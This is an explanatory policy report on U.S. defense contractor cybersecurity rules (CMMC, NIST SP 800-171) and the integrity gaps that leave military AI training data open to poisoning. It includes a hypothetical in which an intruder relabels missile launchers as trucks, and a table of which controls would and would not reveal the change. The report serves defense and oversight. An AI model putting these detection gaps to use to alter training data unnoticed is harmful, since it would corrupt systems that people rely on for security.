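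Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on October 27 that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, the simpler ideas include better CUI marking, more consistent guidance for assessors, and a clearer explanation of which systems an assessment covers. Options that would take longer include giving companies credit for meeting similar security standards, changing the time they have to close certain gaps, and moving to Revision 3 of SP 800-171. The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form.

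Limiting a restart to companies with the most sensitive unclassified data could ease the shortage of assessors. Whether those companies would include ones that label or store training data would depend on how officials defined sensitivity. Congress has separately ordered the Department to develop a security framework for AI and add it to both the DFARS and CMMC (Ferraro, *CMMC for AI*).

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would create grants of up to $100,000 to help small businesses and nontraditional contractors pay for CMMC assessments, according to iQuasar's *Senate NDAA Proposes a CMMC Grant Program*. Companies that have never held a Department contract or subcontract would get priority. The grants would cover only the direct costs of an outside Level 2 assessment, not the security measures that account for most of the cost of compliance. The bill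 would cap the program at $50 million, enough for 500 full grants.

As of October 30, 2026, the Department had approved none of the task force's options and had set no new date for outside assessments.

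## How far the rules would prevent tampering

A contractor that met every requirement for protecting CUI would be hard to break into, and most tampering by outsiders starts with a break-in. But the rules are meant to keep information secret, so they do not require the contractor to check whether anyone has changed its training data. In December 2025 Congress ordered security rules for military AI that would cover data poisoning, but contractors are still waiting for them.

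### A standard for confidentiality

NIST (2020) describes SP 800-171 Revision 2 as a set of requirements for "protecting the confidentiality of CUI", a purpose that does not include integrity. DARPA (2026), the Defense Department's research agency, tells its staff in CMMC training that the requirements are only some of the controls needed even for confidentiality.

NIST derived the 110 requirements from a set of SP 800-53 controls that federal agencies apply to their own moderately sensitive systems. It removed controls that are mainly the government's job, controls it expected any company to have already, and controls not directly related to confidentiality. The tailoring tables at the back of the standard mark the last group "NCO", as does *CUI Overlay*, a supplement to the newer Revision 3.

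SI-7, one of the NCO controls, covers the integrity of software, firmware and information. An agency that applies it must use tools that detect unauthorized changes to the information it chooses to protect. If the agency chose a training set, a hash check like the one described earlier would meet the requirement. Revision 2 has no equivalent requirement for contractors.

NIST carried only part of the federal backup control into its requirements for contractors. According to STIG Viewer, a website that republishes government security controls, agencies must protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of their backups, and they can use hashes and digital signatures to protect integrity. The matching contractor requirement, 3.8.9, covers only confidentiality. NIST also left out a companion control that has agencies test their backups for integrity, and Revision 2 does not require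 contractors to make backups. A company could therefore encrypt its backups and pass its assessment without having a clean copy of its data from before an intrusion.

The guidance on this requirement is a little broader. Truyo's *MP.L2-3.8.9*, a copy of the CMMC text, mentions that CUI should stay unchanged as well as private. But it presents the methods it suggests, such as encrypting files and physically securing them, as ways to ensure confidentiality.

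NIST's choice made sense for the information it had in mind. Once a spy steals the drawing of an aircraft part, the harm is done, but an altered drawing can often be checked against the agency's own copy or the part itself. Labels are harder to check because the contractor may hold the only copy until the first delivery. NIST did caution in Revision 1 that integrity and availability remain a high priority, and noted that many security mechanisms support both confidentiality and integrity.

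ComplianceForge's *Non-Federal Organization (NFO) Controls* argues that defense contractors must also meet 61 controls that NIST expected companies to have without being told. ComplianceForge sells documentation for meeting these controls, so it has a financial interest in that reading. Even if that reading is right, its list of the 61 includes neither SI-7 nor the testing of backups.

Moving to Revision 3, one of the options before the CMMC task force, would not close the gap. *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) gives the new version the same purpose as the old one.

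### The controls one by one

In a hypothetical case, a company labels commercial satellite images for the Department on an unclassified network, treats the labels as CUI, and meets all 110 requirements. An intruder wants to relabel a foreign army's mobile missile launchers as ordinary trucks. The table shows how the main controls would affect the attempt. The last two rows apply only at Level 3, which the Department has suspended.

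| Control | Hinders entry | Hinders alteration | Reveals alteration afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | A little | Yes, if the stolen account can only read the labels | No |
| Multifactor login | Yes, especially against stolen passwords | Only by keeping intruders out | No |
| Separation of duties | No | Partly, if no single account controls data, logs and backups | Partly, by keeping logs out of the intruder's reach |
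| Logging | No | No | Partly; usually shows who saved a file but not which labels changed |
| Monitoring | Partly | Only if staff catch the intruder in time | Rarely |
| Configuration control | Partly, by preventing unsafe settings | Yes for software; for labels only if the company includes them | The same |
| Protection of backups | No | No | Only if the company has a clean backup and compares it |
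| Hunts for intruders (Level 3) | No | Partly, by shortening the intruder's stay | May find the intruder but not the edit |
| Software integrity check (Level 3) | No | Partly, for labeling tools and training scripts | Yes for software, no for labels |

Of these rules, access limits protect best against alteration. Someone who only trains models may need to read the approved labels but not change them. If that person's account is read-only, a thief with the password could copy every label in the collection but could not alter any. Access limits do not give this protection when the stolen account belongs to a labeler, reviewer or administrator, because those jobs require write access.

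Multifactor authentication would have blocked many of the logins made with stolen or guessed passwords in the cases described earlier. It does not help if an intruder takes over an employee's session after the login, or exploits a flaw that requires no login, as the SharePoint attackers did in 2025. Service accounts, like the one intruders took over at the unnamed defense company, are another weak point because they are used by programs, which cannot read a code from a phone.

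Revision 2 requires a company to trace actions to individual users and to protect its logs from tampering, but the company decides which events to record and how long to keep the records. An ordinary file-server log might show when a reviewer's account saved the label file, but not that 60 launchers had been relabeled as trucks. If reviewers save that file dozens of times a day, nobody has a reason to look at that entry. The standard does not require a version history, which would show the change.

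Under configuration control, a company tracks, reviews and approves changes to its systems. Companies normally apply it to hardware, software and settings, so an assessor would probably not ask who approved a change to a label. But the script that converts labels into the training format is software, so a careful company would include it. An intruder who edited the script would then need to get around the approval process or hide the edit, as the SolarWinds hackers hid theirs.

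The Level 3 integrity check covers only software that the company considers critical or essential. The company verifies that software with cryptographic signatures or with a trusted component built into its machines. This could catch someone altering a labeling tool after its developer signed it, but it would not catch an alteration made before signing, as happened at SolarWinds.

The Department chose the 24 Level 3 requirements from SP 800-172 but left out the rule that two people must authorize critical or sensitive operations. If a company applied that rule to its approved datasets, one stolen account would not be enough to change them.

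### How much compliance would help

Most of this protection comes from keeping intruders out or limiting what they can do once inside. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of an intruder getting an account that can edit labels is 10% at a careless company and 2% at a compliant one. Suppose also that each company would notice altered labels one time in five. The chance of an unnoticed alteration is then 8% at the careless company and 1.6% at the compliant one. If the compliant company also compared its data with a protected hash, and this caught nine out of ten alterations, the chance would fall to about 0.2%. The standard requires the measures that lower the chance from 8% to 1.6%, but it doesn't require the hash comparison.

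These figures overstate the rules' effect, because many companies that are supposed to comply probably do not, as the inspector general's audits suggest. The suspension of CMMC's outside assessments may have made things worse. Reagan Roney, the head of a Virginia technology company, said that the "knee-jerk reaction" of affected contractors was to think they no longer had to comply, as Alspach (2026) reported in *CMMC*. They are mistaken, but a contractor that believes this is unlikely to buy new logging software.

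Some companies do more than the standard requires. Many keep offline backups to guard against ransomware, and any program office can require a hash check in a contract. NGA may already have done so in its Sequoia contract.

There is also a good argument against adding a data integrity requirement to the 110 requirements. Most of the companies that would have to pay for it hold drawings, specifications and emails but no training data. A clause used only in contracts for labeling and model development would cost far less and still cover the companies that handle training data, though it would have to apply to their subcontractors too.

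### Data and companies outside the rules

Agencies mark CUI inconsistently, so a company may receive sensor data without being told that it needs protection. The DFARS clause partly addresses this problem. It covers information that the Department marks or identifies in the contract and gives to the contractor, but also information that the contractor collects or develops for the contract, if it belongs to a recognized category of CUI. One such category is technical information that has a military or space application and is subject to controls on its use or release.

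Labels that a contractor makes for the Department can therefore be covered even if nobody has marked them. Labels showing the positions of missile launchers would probably be covered, but those for roads and trees in the same images might not be. A company that wrongly decided its labels were not covered could keep them on a network that meets only the 15 basic requirements, which include neither multifactor login nor a log of who changed which file.

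Public data has even less protection. The basic clause excludes information that the government has released to the public, and neither clause covers a dataset that a company downloads from the internet for its own product. Such data has no secrecy to protect, but someone could still alter the images or labels before the company downloads them, or alter the company's copy afterward.

The rules cover only some of the work that commercial labeling firms do. A prime contractor must pass the DFARS clause on to a subcontractor whose work involves covered defense information. But a firm that labels data for a commercial AI model, as Mercor did, may have no connection to a defense contract at the time. If the Department later buys the model, the rules do not apply to the earlier labeling. The DFARS clause, like the basic one, also exempts contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products.

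A server that a contractor rents from a cloud service has to meet a stricter integrity standard than the contractor's own file server. Cloud services must match the federal FedRAMP Moderate baseline, which draws on the same SP 800-53 controls as SP 800-171 but keeps SI-7 and the testing of backups, both of which SP 800-171 leaves out.

This may do little to protect a training set from tampering. The provider mainly checks its own software and settings, and it cannot tell whether a customer's reviewer meant to relabel an image. An intruder using the reviewer's account could make the change through the normal screen. Many storage services can keep all earlier versions of a file and prevent anyone from deleting them, but the customer often has to turn those features on.

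On classified systems, the government can require any control in SP 800-53, including SI-7. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's manual for contractors has used moderate confidentiality and low integrity as its default, but a program can require higher levels. The program office for a missile-warning model would have good reason to do so, but its choice would probably not be public.

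### What contractors must report

The DFARS clause is broader on paper than the security standard behind it, because it defines compromise to include unauthorized modification or destruction of information as well as disclosure. A contractor that discovers an intruder must review the affected systems for evidence of compromise and identify the specific data involved. If the intruder could have reached a training set, the contractor should therefore check whether labels were changed as well as whether they were stolen.

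The Department's reporting form gives contractors less encouragement to do this. In the Department's published list of the form's fields, the choices for the type of compromise have been unauthorized access, unauthorized release, unknown and not applicable, with no option for alteration. A contractor can describe an altered file in the narrative section, but a busy company could complete the form honestly without considering whether files had been altered.

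Adding alteration to the form would be easy, but asking how the contractor checked for it would be more useful. A contractor's statement that it found no sign of altered data is nearly worthless unless it compared its datasets with protected copies.

Contractors must keep copies of their systems for 90 days, but these copies show the data as it was when the company found the intruder, which may be months after the intruder changed the labels.

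### The security framework for military AI

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, addresses many of these gaps. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The section requires the secretary of defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI systems that the Department acquires. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering by adversaries, theft, insider threats, continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

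The definition of the technology to be protected is the most important part for training data. It includes the "data used in the development of such system", along with source code, the model's parameters and the software used to evaluate it. The data need not be CUI. A training set built from public wildfire images would be covered if the Department acquired the resulting model. The software that runs the model's tests seems to be covered too.

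The secretary must then amend the DFARS, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework. The framework applies to any entity that develops, deploys, stores or hosts the covered technology under a contract or other agreement with the Department. A company that labels images directly for NGA, which is part of the Department, should qualify because the data is itself a component of the technology. A labeling firm whose only contract is with a prime contractor does not clearly fit the definition, but the Department could require primes to pass the requirements on, as it does with the existing DFARS clause.

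The framework's value for missile warning could also depend on how officials balance two of its requirements. It must give priority to the most highly capable AI systems that would most interest attackers, and a small program that sorts infrared tracks is not highly capable in the way a large language model is. But the framework must also be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could do, and by that measure a missile-warning model should rank near the top.

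The secretary must also weigh the benefits of any new security requirement against the drawbacks of slowing down AI development. Companies can use this to argue against expensive measures. The argument is weak against hashing a dataset and keeping a protected copy, which are cheap, but stronger against hiring a second team to label a sample independently.

The framework must use existing standards as far as feasible, including NIST's Special Publication 800 series. If officials simply extended SP 800-171, the framework would lack the main integrity control, SI-7, which NIST left out of that standard. But SP 800-53, in the same series, includes SI-7, so officials could apply it to training data without writing a new control.

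### Deadlines and the CMMC suspension

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. It only required the Department to give Congress a progress report by June 16, 2026, and to include a timetable in the framework. Ferraro points out that CMMC began with a similar order in the fiscal 2020 act and took years to come into effect.

Section 1512 of the same act sets firmer deadlines but covers the Department's own conduct. It requires a Department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity, also by June 16, and a report to Congress on current practices and gaps by August 31. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists the threats the policy must address, including model tampering and attacks through suppliers. The policy must also set standards for testing and auditing AI systems to protect them from corruption and unauthorized manipulation.

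The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) mentions data poisoning in its summary of section 1512, but the statute names it only in section 1513. A policy under section 1512 could still cover poisoning as a supply chain attack. The report describes two other provisions that might help. Section 1533 creates a team to develop a Department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures and security requirements. Section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign governments.

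It is unclear whether the Department met any of the 2026 deadlines. About three weeks before the August deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the section 1512 report as still owed, but that does not mean the report was late. The Department sends such reports to congressional committees and does not always publish them, so the lack of a public report is weak evidence that it missed a deadline. More important for contractors, neither section set a deadline for new contract rules.

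Section 1513 remains law, but the suspension of CMMC removed the most obvious way to check that contractors follow the new framework. The act requires the Department to build on existing programs such as CMMC, and an outside assessor examining a company's network could have checked its training data on the same visit. With outside Level 2 assessments on hold, the Department could still put AI requirements into the DFARS, but most companies would assess their own compliance.

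The future of outside checks is also uncertain. Part of the CMMC task force's job is to look at alternatives to third-party compliance structures, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*. The Washington Examiner article reports that an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 promotes AI for cyber defense but rejects a new licensing regime for AI development. Officials could still adopt a strong rule on training data, but these moves suggest they will prefer one that companies can follow without much inspection.

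Self-assessment might work better for data integrity than for most other requirements, if officials design it well. A contractor could send the government a hash of each dataset on the day it is approved. The government could then request the dataset at any time and check it against the hash in minutes, without sending an assessor or trusting the contractor's score. This would reveal changes made after approval, but not labels that were already wrong when the dataset was approved.

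### Bills on AI incidents

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) would for the first time explicitly require military AI contractors to report altered training data. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill on June 2, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. Contractors would have to report "poisoning, corruption, manipulation, or unauthorized alteration" of training data within 72 hours of discovery. The report would have to state, if known, whether anyone had accessed, altered or poisoned the training or evaluation data. The Department would then have a week to notify the armed services committees.

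The bill would require only some contractors to answer this question, which is missing from the current form. The duty would apply to companies that provide the Department with a "frontier" model, meaning a general-purpose or other large-scale model that the secretary designates as important to national security. A company that supplied only a small track sorter would probably be exempt, and so would a labeling firm. A frontier developer would have to report a compromise in its data supply chain that could affect the model, but it could report one at a labeling firm only if the firm discovered the compromise and told the developer.

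Another part of the bill might do more for missile warning. It would require a senior official to give written approval before the military deploys AI for "high-consequence" uses. The official would first have to make sure that the Department had tested the use realistically, under adversarial conditions where feasible, and had set up logging, continuous monitoring and fallback procedures. These rules are not limited to frontier models. The bill does not name missile warning among the categories the secretary must designate, but they include other uses that the secretary finds could cause strategic surprise or major mission failure.

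A House subcommittee's draft for the fiscal 2027 defense bill would combine AI incident reporting, vulnerability management, and protection for people who disclose problems, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*. That protection could be particularly valuable for labels, because a labeler who notices that finished work has changed may be the only person who knows. But an incident system would do little against tampering unless it defined altered training data as an incident and its duties extended to the companies that make the labels.

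Like the existing 72-hour rule, all of these reporting duties would begin only when a contractor discovers an attack. They would help the government warn other contractors about the attack, but would not help anyone discover it.

### The 2025 guidance on AI data

The best official instructions for protecting training data are voluntary. The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners advises organizations to get data from reliable sources and record where it came from. It recommends using hashes to check data in storage and transit, and digital signatures to authenticate later revisions. It also suggests tracking data in a signed record that people can add to but not otherwise change. These measures would fill most of the gap that NIST's tailoring left. The guidance was written partly for defense contractors, but it binds them only if a contract requires it. A program office could add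 that requirement to its next labeling contract without waiting for section 1513.
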